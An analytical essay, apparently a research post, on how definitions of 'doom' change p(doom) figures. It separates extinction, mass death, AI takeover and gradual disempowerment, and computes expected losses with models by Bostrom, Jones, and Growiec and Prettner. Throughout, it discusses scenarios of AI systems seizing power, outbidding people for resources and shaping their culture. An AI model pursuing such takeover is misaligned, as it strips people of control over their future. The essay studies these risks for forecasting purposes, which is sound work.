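Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich and comfortable, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive is no longer profitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the relative kind an enormous loss of human potential, whether or not living standards fall. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for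 Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and eventually can't afford to survive, without any single agent or defining event causing it.

Someone who counts life under AI rule as doom has to say what people lost. David Manheim, commenting on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), objected that "disempowerment" implies losing control that people currently have, but writers don't define that control. The objection is reasonable because most individuals today have almost no influence over the course of history. Kulveit and colleagues can answer it in part. People can collectively vote, strike, boycott and revolt, which gives them leverage because governments and companies still need people's cooperation. Losing that leverage would be a real loss, although it is hard to say how much of it people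 have now.

Someone who counts a sudden coup by AI systems as doom, but not a gradual transfer of power, has to explain why the same distribution of power would be acceptable because it took 40 years. They could say that people agreed to each step, but Kulveit and colleagues expect anyone who refuses to lose out to competitors, so the agreement would not be entirely free.

The process also may not run to the end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies and governments still needed people, the loss of influence might stop at a point where people could reverse it.

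#### A takeover that ends

Suppose AI systems seized power in 2060, people won it back in 2110, and humanity then fully recovered. Bostrom and Ord would not call this an existential catastrophe, even if 3 billion people had died, because the loss was not permanent. If "doom" means existential catastrophe, then people who lived their whole lives under AI rule did not live through doom. Under a definition based on deaths, 50 years of subjection would not count as doom either if the takeover killed no one.

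It may also be unclear whether people had really reversed the takeover. Spacecraft the AI systems had sent towards other galaxies might be impossible to catch, so people could regain Earth and still lose most of the reachable universe. And if AI systems had run the schools and written most of the books for two generations, people might use their new freedom to pursue aims the AI systems had taught them.

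### Permanence and severity

Whether a future under AI rule counts as doom depends on its permanence and severity. Permanence is whether people could ever undo the loss of control, and severity is how bad the result is compared with life today or with what the future could have been. Forecasters can't observe either by the date a question has to resolve.

If AI systems take power in 2080 and a question closes in 2100, the judges have 20 years of evidence on whether AI rule is permanent. A failed uprising in 2090 doesn't show that one in 2190 would fail, and nobody in 2100 could check whether an AI would keep a promise to hand back power in 2150. In the example of the takeover that ends in 2110, judges in 2100 would have seen 40 years of uninterrupted AI rule and might well have called it permanent.

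Survival under AI rule may also be temporary. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 forecast by the researcher Andrew Critch, who gave an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He assigned 40 of those 50 percentage points to the period between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. If those dates were right, judges in 2039 might find billions of people alive and record a survivable outcome when the process leading to extinction had already begun.

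Severity is no easier to judge. Living standards in 2100 will be measurable, but relative disempowerment would probably come with rapid growth and apparent prosperity that hid the shift in power. Asking people whether they were satisfied might not help, because culture shapes what people want, and AI systems could by then be producing most of that culture. People might say they were happy because life was good, or because they had learned to want what they were given. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process could cause types of harm that people can't easily recognise in advance.

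Comparing the outcome with humanity's full potential is even worse, because nobody can see the future that didn't happen. Forecasters also disagree about how much potential people must lose for an outcome to count as doom. One of Nesov's commenters said that a future with only 1% of the possible value could still be amazingly good, and so used "existential catastrophe" only for losses of more than 99.999%. If value were proportional to the number of galaxies, people would be at that cutoff if they kept 40,000 of the 4 billion, and at a 50% cutoff if they kept 2 billion.

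When FRI designed its 2023 study of disagreement about AI, it first wanted a definition closer to Ord's. It struggled to find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or the destruction of humanity's potential, so it settled on thresholds for population and economic output.

Forecasters could ask about signs of lost control that judges can check. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI systems' share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. A reader suggested to FRI that it could define control by whether the AI systems in charge could easily kill or torture people. Judges could answer such questions in 2100 with some confidence. But nobody knows what level of any economic or political measure marks the point of no return, and Kulveit and colleagues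 list this as an open research question. Even if it were clear who held power in 2100, people could still disagree about whether the result was doom.

### Separate numbers for death and disempowerment

Nesov considers the word "doom" hopeless and wants people to say how much permanent disempowerment they expect. He points out that a 20% chance of doom is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe, if the speaker expects AI systems to take nearly everything and doesn't call that doom. A listener may conclude that humanity has an 80% chance of keeping control of its future.

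The ambiguity can also make a forecast sound more alarming than it is. Someone who privately puts extinction at only 50% might announce a very high p(doom) and defend it by counting moderate disempowerment as doom. Nesov compares both habits to a motte-and-bailey, in which a person defends a modest claim when challenged but benefits when others believe a bolder one.

The technical term, "existential risk", is also ambiguous. Nesov cites an interview in which Ben Mann of Anthropic put existential risk from AI at 0–10%. If Mann meant extinction, Nesov's expectation of widespread disempowerment would not contradict him, but if Mann was using Bostrom's definition, the two disagree sharply. One LessWrong reader reversed Nesov's usage, taking "x-risk" to mean that everyone dies and "doom" to mean a bad future that people might survive.

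Readers can infer little about the chance of survivable disempowerment from a single figure unless it is near 0% or 100%. A 95% chance of extinction leaves at most 5% for survivable disempowerment, and a 2% chance of any existential catastrophe leaves at most 2%. But if someone gives a 20% chance of extinction and no other figure, their chance of survivable disempowerment could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

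The organiser of the Effective Altruism Forum poll also asked people to specify whether their estimates included disempowerment. The median estimates were 15% for mass death and 15% for disempowerment without mass death, both assuming AGI, and the median for doom was also 15%. Only 12 people answered the question about mass death, and fewer answered those about disempowerment and doom. One person, who put disempowerment at 60% and catastrophe much lower, said that for someone with such views it was very important to know whether disempowerment counted.

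Nesov separates extinction from disempowerment, so a takeover that killed 7 billion people and left 1 billion alive would go in the same category as one that killed nobody. The poll instead separates mass loss of life from disempowerment without it, which is more useful to someone who wants to know their chance of being killed. But it doesn't show whether the survivors of a disaster would be free. Nesov also points out that people could survive in conditions much worse than disempowerment alone, for example if AI systems changed them in cruel ways, and that no common word covers both these outcomes and extinction.

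A forecaster could avoid most of this confusion by giving one probability that AI kills most people by a stated date, another that people have lost control by then, and a third that both happen. Readers who regard permanent AI rule as a catastrophe could then add the first two and subtract the third, while readers who agree with Barnett could use only the first.

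## How far can one set of beliefs move the headline number?

Imagine a forecaster who has made up her mind about AI and never changes it. She is invented, and so are her probabilities for the six outcomes by 2100:

- (A) AI systems take over and everyone dies: 5%
- (B) AI systems take over and most people die: 5%
- (C) AI systems take over and few people die: 10%
- (D) no takeover, but an AI disaster kills 10% to 50% of people and civilisation recovers: 4%
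- (E) gradual loss of control, or a permanent dystopia, without a takeover: 6%
- (F) none of these: 70%

For simplicity, suppose that she considers every loss of control in B, C and E permanent, and that her 70% contains no AI disasters. She would then answer 5% if asked how likely AI is to kill everyone, and 30% if asked how likely any of the bad outcomes is. The table gives her answers under these and other definitions.

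| Definition | Outcomes included | Her answer | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | A | 5% | Hubinger; the 2022 tournament, which allowed for a few thousand survivors |
| Extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years | A and the most extreme cases of B | 5–10% | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| More than half of humanity dies | A, B | 10% | Christiano, for his 20% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies | A, B, D | 14% | the 2022 tournament; Metaculus |
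| AI takeover | A, B, C | 20% | Samotsvety; Karnofsky; Christiano, for his 22% |
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | A, B, C and perhaps E | 20–26% | AI Impacts |
| Existential catastrophe | A, B, C, E | 26% | Bostrom; Ord |
| Extinction, loss of half the population, or very low well-being | A, B and the miserable parts of C, D and E | 10–30% | Rosenberg and colleagues, in their wider list |
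| Any of the bad outcomes | A, B, C, D, E | 30% | possibly Amodei, for "really, really badly" |

Even when the question uses the technical term "existential catastrophe", her answer depends on the definition. She gives 26% under Ord's definition but at most 10% under the one Rosenberg and colleagues used, unless they would count a world where AI systems own the economy as a collapse. Carlsmith counts only catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI systems, so under his definition she would drop E and answer about 20%.

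She would answer the AI Impacts question with 20% to 26% if she thinks life under AI rule is about as bad as extinction. If she doesn't, she would leave out C and could answer as low as 10%.

### Lower thresholds

Her answers stop at 30% because every definition in the table requires a huge disaster. Smaller disasters fall under F, and forecasts that include them can be much higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports one such forecast, from a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

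The institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. For the same deadline, the median expert gave this a 1% chance if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Even compared with the rapid scenario, the lower threshold makes the median estimate about 12 times as high.

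The threshold can also change which group looks more worried. The median superforecaster gave the smaller event a 70% chance, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. But in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 0.73% chance, compared with 5% for experts. The two surveys had different participants, so the threshold may not explain the whole reversal.

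A low threshold can also include outcomes without deaths. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the Delphi study with 272 participants, lists "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" as a third way to qualify as catastrophic, besides deaths and financial losses. C and E could qualify this way even if nobody died.

### Which numbers can be compared?

The probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 can't be higher than the probability that it kills at least 10% of humanity by then, because the first can't happen without the second. An exception would be an extinction in which AI killed nobody, for instance because it stopped people from having children. The invented forecaster's probabilities are consistent with this rule, at 5% for extinction and 14% for killing at least 10% of humanity.

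The rule only works if both numbers refer to the same causes and the same period. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, the question about extinction given AGI by 2070 didn't require AI to be the cause, in the wording that Hadshar quotes. An answer could include extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic, so a participant could give extinction a higher probability than an AI catastrophe without contradiction.

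Extinction through takeover can't be more probable than takeover, for the same reason. But extinction by AI in general can be more probable than takeover, because it includes cases without a takeover, such as the terrorists with their pathogen.

Either takeover or mass death (at least 10% of people dying) can be the more likely outcome, because each can happen without the other. The invented forecaster gives takeover 20% and mass death 14%. If she moved 9 percentage points from C (takeover without mass death) to D (mass death without takeover), she would give takeover 11% and mass death 23%.

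Subtracting a person's probability of mass death from their probability of takeover gives the lowest probability they can consistently assign to a takeover without mass death. For the invented forecaster, this minimum is 20 − 14, or 6%. Her actual probability, C, is 10%, because 4 percentage points of her 14% come from disasters without a takeover.

### Samotsvety and the superforecasters

This rule helps to compare the 25% that Samotsvety (2022) gave for AI takeover by 2100 with the 2.13% that the tournament's superforecasters gave for mass death. Takeovers with few deaths could explain the whole gap of about 23 percentage points only if at most one takeover in 12 would kill more than 10% of people.

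Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts don't include this share. The table shows what different shares would imply.

| Share of takeovers that kill more than 10% of people | Chance of mass death through takeover | Gap explained by survivable takeovers | Gap left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 2.1% | 22.9 points | none |
| 25% | 6.3% | 18.8 points | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 12.5% | 12.5 points | 10.4 points |
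| 75% | 18.8% | 6.3 points | 16.6 points |

Christiano's figures imply that about half of takeovers kill most people, as do the invented forecaster's. If Samotsvety's members agreed, survivable takeovers would explain slightly more than half of the gap, and the other 10 points or so would have to be real disagreement about what AI will do. That disagreement would be larger if the members also expected some AI disasters without a takeover, since those would raise their probability of mass death but not their 25% for takeover.

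Survivable takeovers explain nearly all of the gap only if Samotsvety's members were about as optimistic as the Effective Altruism Forum forecaster, and few published estimates are that optimistic.

The 25% is conditional on no other catastrophe coming first, but this condition makes little difference. Hadshar lists the superforecasters' probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 as 9.05%. Even if all of those catastrophes came first and made a takeover impossible, the 25% would fall only to about 23%.

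### Common errors

#### Subtracting medians

The subtraction above works for one person's probabilities but not for a group's medians. Suppose two colleagues join the invented forecaster, and each of the three gives a probability of takeover and a probability that a takeover kills most people.

| | Takeover | Takeover that kills most people | Takeover that most people survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented forecaster | 20% | 10% | 10% |
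| First colleague | 15% | 14% | 1% |
| Second colleague | 60% | 58% | 2% |
| Median | 20% | 14% | 2% |

Subtracting the medians gives a 6% chance of a takeover that most people survive. None of the three believes this, and the correct median is 2%.

Dividing medians causes the same problem. To estimate how much of all catastrophic risk this century experts attribute to AI, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's ratio first and then took the median. The result was about two-thirds if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Dividing the median for AI (10%) by the median for all causes (15%) also gives two-thirds in the rapid scenario, but the two methods can give different results.

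#### Adding overlapping events

The invented forecaster gives a 20% chance of takeover and a 14% chance that at least 10% of people die. Adding these gives 34%, more than her total for all the bad outcomes, because both figures include outcomes A and B. Subtracting the 10% she gives to A and B together leaves a 24% chance of takeover, deaths on that scale, or both.

Samotsvety (2024) estimated how likely various dangers were to cause more than a million direct deaths in any one of the next ten years. The group gave 10% for AI, 12% for a third world war and 2.2% for biological weapons. Adding these probabilities would give too high a total, because if someone used an AI-invented biological weapon in a world war, the same deaths could count under all three headings.

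#### Dividing numbers with different windows

Dividing this 10% by Samotsvety's earlier 25% doesn't show that 40% of AI takeovers would kill a million people, because the 10% covers only ten years and the 25% covers the rest of the century. The causes also differ, since some members included wars fought with AI in the 10%. Different members may also have answered each time.

Extending the shorter forecast to 2100 wouldn't solve the problem. A constant 10% chance per decade would add up to about 55% over 75 years, but the danger from AI probably won't be constant. In the 2026 survey's rapid scenario, the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so half of the danger comes before 2050, in roughly the first third of the period.

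#### Mixing conditional and unconditional estimates

One published summary of Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts compared the group's 25% chance of AI takeover with its 38% chance of any existential catastrophe from AI, and concluded that takeover made up about two-thirds of the danger. The member who had compiled the forecasts pointed out that only the 38% was conditional on AGI. Samotsvety had also given an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Dividing 25% by 81% gives a 31% chance of takeover if such AI arrives, which raises takeover's share of the danger to about 82% (31 ÷ 38). This share is approximate, because the 38% was conditional on AGI by 2070 rather than transformative AI by 2100.

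In the 2024 exercise, one Samotsvety member avoided this problem by also estimating how likely the condition was. They gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of AI causing a million deaths in a year at 70% with superintelligence and 20% without it. The overall probability is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%, but a headline could also have used the 70% or the 20%.

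The experts' estimates also depended on the exact condition. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, their median for extinction by 2100 was 6% if AGI arrived by 2070, but 3% if "transformative AI" did. The organisers defined transformative AI as world economic output growing to more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year. The superforecasters' median was 1% in both cases.

Mixing the two kinds of estimate can also create a false trend. The tournament's experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 without assuming anything about the speed of progress. The 2026 experts gave 2% if progress is slow. A reader comparing only these numbers might think experts had become six times less worried. But someone with the 2026 medians who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would give 6% overall. Their figure could be as high as 10% if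 they were sure of rapid progress. The 2026 experts do seem somewhat less worried than the tournament's, but this may be only because the institute asked different people.

#### Averaging without saying how

Samotsvety's 10% for AI combines probabilities from six members: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%. The median is 13%, and the ordinary average is 17%. Samotsvety could therefore have published 17% instead of 10% with the same six forecasts and the same definition of the event.

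## What is the expected loss to people alive today?

A forecaster's expected fatalities are the probability of each outcome times the share of people who die in it, summed over all outcomes. This is the simplest form of present-generation accounting, which counts only losses to people alive now. The table shows the calculation for the invented forecaster, with an assumed death rate for each outcome.

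| Outcome by 2100 | Probability | Share who die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: takeover, everyone dies | 5% | 100% | 5.0% |
| B: takeover, most people die | 5% | 80% | 4.0% |
| C: takeover, few people die | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| D: disaster without takeover | 4% | 20% | 0.8% |
| E: gradual loss of control or dystopia | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| F: none of these | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 10.0% |

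The expected loss totals 10% of humanity, or about 820 million people, although she gives a 76% chance that AI kills nobody (E and F). If everyone faces the same risk, each person's chance of being killed by AI is also 10%.

The expected share of people killed is twice her 5% probability of extinction, because that probability leaves out deaths in disasters that some people survive. Her 20% probability of takeover overstates the deaths, because it counts the survivors of B and C as dead. By her estimates, a takeover kills 46% of people on average (9.2 ÷ 20), close to Greenblatt's estimate of about 50%.

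An extinction probability can never be higher than expected deaths from the same causes, but a takeover probability can be higher or lower than expected deaths. For example, if she moved 9 percentage points from C to D, her probability of takeover (11%) would be lower than her expected deaths (11.6%).

The 10% refers to whoever is alive when the disaster happens, and many people alive today will have died of other causes by then. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes for simplicity that 2.5% of people die each year. At that rate, only about 37% of people alive today would still be alive in 40 years. Extinction then would kill everyone on Earth but only that 37% of today's population, so a strict count of losses to people alive today requires estimates of when extinction might happen as well as how likely it is.

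Expected fatalities are also the same whether there is a 10% chance that everyone dies or a certainty that 10% of people die. Jones (2023) weighs these two risks equally in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an economic analysis, because each person faces a 10% chance of death either way. He notes that many people feel the two should not count equally, which could justify more caution about extinction.

### Bounds from casualty thresholds

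Few forecasters say what share of people would die in each outcome, but probabilities for two death tolls are enough to set limits on the expected loss. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.13% chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it causes extinction, defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. Someone who accepts both forecasts must put a 1.75% chance on AI killing more than 10% of humanity without causing extinction.

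If all those other disasters only just pass the 10% threshold, expected deaths are at their minimum of 0.38% + (1.75% × 0.1), or about 0.56% of humanity. If they all kill nearly everyone, expected deaths are about 2.13%. The tournament's experts gave 12% and 3%, so the same calculation gives a minimum of 3% + (9% × 0.1), or 3.9%, and a maximum of 12%.

The superforecasters' expected loss is roughly 46 million to 175 million people, and the experts' is 320 million to 980 million. The ranges don't overlap, so different beliefs about how many people would survive a catastrophe can't explain the whole disagreement between the groups.

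These limits hold exactly for one person's probabilities but not for a group's medians. Each person's expected share of people killed by such disasters must lie between their probabilities of extinction and catastrophe, so the group's median share must lie between the medians of those two probabilities. This guarantees only that the median share is between 0.38% and 2.13% for superforecasters and between 3% and 12% for experts. The higher minimums of 0.56% and 3.9% also assume that a typical forecaster gives both median probabilities. An average that weights every forecaster equally would use the mean probabilities, which could be much higher.

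A higher death threshold gives a narrower range of expected deaths. In FRI's 2023 study of disagreement, the concerned group's median probability that AI kills more than 60% of people within five years was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%. Expected deaths from such events are therefore between 19% and 32% of the population for someone who holds the concerned group's median, and between 0.6% and 1% for someone who holds the sceptics'. These ranges exclude disasters below the threshold, such as one that kills half of humanity.

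The 10% threshold also leaves out smaller disasters, and the five-year window leaves out those that kill people more slowly. Suppose someone with the superforecasters' figures also gave a 10% chance of an AI disaster that kills between a million people and a tenth of humanity. This would add between 0.001 and 1 percentage point to their expected deaths. At the upper end, it would nearly triple the minimum of 0.56%.

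### Years of life gained and lost

Expected fatalities measure what people could lose from AI but not what they could gain. Bostrom argues that comparing the two matters because about 170,000 people already die each day. He likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

His simplest model considers only people alive now and compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises average life expectancy when

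(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The general version is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates without and with superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If people valued each future year 3% less than the one before, as in some of Bostrom's later models, the highest acceptable risk would be 44% even with the 1,400-year life expectancy. Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and his more detailed models allow for waiting, risk aversion and differences between people.

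Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom derives the best delay as

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the chance of extinction if the launch happens today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. If work reduces the risk by 10% a year, an initial risk of 50% justifies waiting about nine years, while a risk of 20% justifies only eight months.

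These calculations assume that a failure kills everyone, because Bostrom uses P(doom) to mean the probability of extinction. In a footnote, he allows it to be read more broadly as the expected share of people who die. He also says the highest tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence is "plausibly as high as 100%", since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

Whether that follows depends on how long the survivors live. Suppose a misaligned AI kills half of humanity. If the survivors receive the same medicine and live 1,400 years, the average person gets 700 years, so life expectancy would increase even if takeover were certain. If they live the usual 40 years, the average is 20, so takeover would halve life expectancy. The highest acceptable probability of takeover would then be 98.6%, barely above the 97% for extinction.

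The assumed lifespan of survivors also affects how long to delay AI. With a 50% chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity, the best delay falls from nine years to about three if survivors live 1,400 years, but hardly changes if they live 40. The 40-year case deserves at least as much attention, because an AI that cared about people just enough to leave them alone might not give them rejuvenation medicine.

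### Economic growth against extinction

Economists have asked a similar question about income. Their models include future people as well as those alive now, but discount later welfare, so the near future counts for more. In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should continue until

v(c) = g ÷ δ

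where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is now about 6, because people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000.

With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, g ÷ δ is 10. A year of life becomes more valuable to people as they get richer, so society should use AI until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, Jones finds that society should use AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 but carries a total extinction risk of about 33%. At a coefficient of 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, g ÷ δ is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so society should not start. Jones says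 he made up the 1% and 2% to illustrate the trade-off.

His second model replaces the annual risk with a single risk that "every human dies" when society adopts AI. The highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with successful AI)

With a coefficient of 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1%, because that coefficient limits how much consumption can improve a life. Longer lives raise it much more. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk at 10% growth is 29%.

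*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a far more cautious result. They compare welfare in a world that never builds transformative AI, W₀, with

W = (1 − p₃) × Wₐ

where p₃ is the chance that an AI which takes over is misaligned and Wₐ is welfare if it is aligned. In their main example, AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%, the discount rate is 3% and the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5. Society should then accept at most a 0.28% chance of misalignment. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but their table and conclusions show that this is a misprint.) At a coefficient of 1, the acceptable risk is 45%, so their low figure depends mainly on how little people gain from becoming very rich.

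They define AI doom as human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but this formula gives a misaligned takeover a value of zero, the same as death. A person who lived comfortably under AI rule for 60 years would therefore count as having died. They also mention psychological suffering under AI rule and gradual disempowerment as possible side effects of rapid growth, but their equations represent these as a rising risk of extinction.

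Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people should pay for safety. Even with a coefficient of 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If half of humanity survived and shared in the growth, and each person had an even chance of being in that half, the same formula would give about 65%. That is still most of their consumption, so allowing for survivors doesn't overturn the paper's conclusion that society spends too little on AI safety.

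Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending much more than they do now to prevent catastrophes. This analysis multiplies the reduction in each citizen's risk of death by the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. At Jones's figure of about $10 million, reducing every American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person, or about $3.4 trillion for 340 million people. If a policy reduced the probability of takeover by 0.1 percentage points, and half of Americans would have survived the takeover, its benefit in lives saved would be $1.7 trillion.

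### Adding survivors to the models

The models of Bostrom, Jones, and Growiec and Prettner can all include survivors with one change:

highest acceptable probability of takeover = highest acceptable probability of extinction ÷ share of value lost in a takeover

The share of value lost is measured against a future with successful AI. If everyone dies, the share is 100% and the original result is unchanged. If half of people die and the rest enjoy all the benefits of AI, the share is 50%, so the acceptable probability doubles, up to a maximum of 100%. If the survivors live only as well as they would have without AI, the share is more than 50%.

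The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures, assuming that a takeover kills half of humanity. Bostrom's second row is also calculated, using his formula.

| Model | Acceptable risk if everyone dies | If survivors live as they would without AI | If survivors share the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, no discounting | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Bostrom, 3% discount rate | 44% | 61% | 88% |
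| Jones, 10% growth, coefficient of 2 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| Jones, the same with half the death rate | 29% | 45% | 58% |
| Growiec and Prettner, main example | 0.28% | 0.56% | 0.56% |

Whether survivors share the benefits matters little if the benefits are only extra consumption, because in the models, being alive is worth much more than being rich. It matters more if AI also extends lives.

The gap between 97% and 0.28% is much larger than any change from accounting for survivors. Bostrom assumes that successful AI multiplies life expectancy by 35 and doesn't discount the extra years in his simplest model. Growiec and Prettner leave out longer lives, discount the future and assume that extra consumption soon adds little to welfare. Anyone choosing between these results should therefore look first at what each assumes successful AI would give people.

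The choice of p(doom) can still reverse a decision. With a coefficient of 3, 10% growth and a halved death rate, Jones's model gives an acceptable extinction risk of 26.5%. A government would reject AI if it used the invented forecaster's 30% for any of the bad outcomes as the risk of adopting it, but would accept AI if it used her 10% for expected deaths. Using 30% counts all survivors as dead, while using 10% assumes they enjoy all the benefits of AI. If people who lost control lived only as well as they would have without AI, the correct figure would be about 14%, and the government would still accept AI.

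### Losses other than death

Expected fatalities don't count the loss of liberty. The invented forecaster gives a 16.8% chance that a person survives but loses control to AI or ends up in a dystopia: 1% in B, 9.8% in C and 6% in E. If she thinks this removes 30% of the value of a life, her expected loss rises from 10% to about 15%. If she considers it as bad as death, her expected loss is 26.8%. If she thinks most people would be happier under AI rule, her expected loss could be below 10%.

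The published models would not help her choose a weight, because they measure welfare by length of life, quality of life or consumption. Bostrom's term for quality of life could include liberty, but he doesn't estimate its value. If AI systems took over, killed nobody and left people exactly as rich and long-lived as they would have been without AI, all three models would rate the result no worse than never building AI, so a government that used them could accept that takeover even if it were certain.

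Some survivors might be worse off than the dead. Growiec and Prettner exclude this possibility by assuming that nobody's welfare falls below zero, the value they give to death. If half of humanity died in a takeover and the survivors' lives were as bad as ordinary lives are good, the average loss per person would be greater than from extinction. In Jones's example with an acceptable extinction risk of 4.9%, the acceptable risk of such a takeover would be 3.3%.

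Forgone life extension is harder to classify as a loss because the answer depends on which outcome it is compared with. Someone who lives another 40 years under AI rule loses no years compared with a world that never builds superintelligence. Compared with Bostrom's successful outcome, they lose 1,360 years and keep 3% of their possible lifespan, or 56% of its value at his 3% discount rate. A permanent ban on superintelligence would cause the same loss of years, so anyone who counts this loss against AI rule should also count it against the ban.

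The deaths of an 80-year-old and a 10-year-old are counted equally in expected fatalities, although the child probably loses many more years. Bostrom points out that older and sicker people have more reason to want superintelligence soon, since they may not live long enough to benefit from a safer version. But they may also care about other people, and a grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake.

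## What is the expected loss when future generations count?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and the war that kills everyone would kill 82 million more.

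His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole possible history of civilisation were a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. The survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and their descendants could live through the rest of that history, but a war that killed everyone would leave no descendants. Rendall, of the University of Nottingham, cites an estimate that this second war would be "something like a million times worse".

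Parfit expected two groups with very different values to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness, while people who care more about science, art and progress towards a just world would regret the future achievements that were lost.

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also includes disasters that people survive but can never recover from, because these destroy most of the same future. Longtermists measure loss by the value of the whole future, so they distinguish disasters mainly by whether people can recover. By this measure, a pandemic that killed 4 billion people would be a small loss if civilisation fully recovered, while a permanent AI takeover that killed nobody could be almost as bad as extinction.

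### One forecaster's loss

The calculation has the same form as expected fatalities, with the future's value in place of the people killed:

expected loss = the sum, over all outcomes, of probability × share of the future's value lost

The table applies it to the invented forecaster. The middle columns show the results if a civilisation run by AI systems is worth nothing in itself, and the last two show them if it has half the value of a future in which people stay in control.

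| Outcome by 2100 | Probability | Share lost if an AI-run future is worthless | Expected loss | Share lost if it keeps half the value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: takeover, everyone dies | 5% | 100% | 5.00% | 50% | 2.5% |
| B: takeover, most people die | 5% | 99% | 4.95% | 50% | 2.5% |
| C: takeover, few people die | 10% | 99% | 9.90% | 50% | 5.0% |
| D: disaster without takeover | 4% | 5% | 0.20% | 5% | 0.2% |
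| E: gradual loss of control or dystopia | 6% | 90% | 5.40% | 90% | 5.4% |
| F: none of these | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 25.45% | | 15.6% |

The shares of value lost are assumptions. The 99% for B and C means that the survivors' world is worth 1% of what humanity could have had, which is a high estimate if value grows with resources. Nesov's survivors, with one star out of 4 billion galaxies, would keep far less. The 5% for D allows for a slow or incomplete recovery.

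Whether people survive a takeover hardly affects her total. If every takeover killed everyone, the 25.45% would rise to 25.6%, and if every takeover were as mild as C, it would fall to 25.4%. Her expected fatalities in those two cases would be 20.8% and 1.2% of humanity. If an AI-run future keeps half the value, the deaths make no difference, because the 50% applies whether or not any humans survive.

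The largest single loss in the middle columns comes from C, but C contributes only 0.2 of the 10 percentage points in her expected fatalities. A politician who cared mainly about the distant future would put C first, even though someone who wanted to save lives could almost ignore it.

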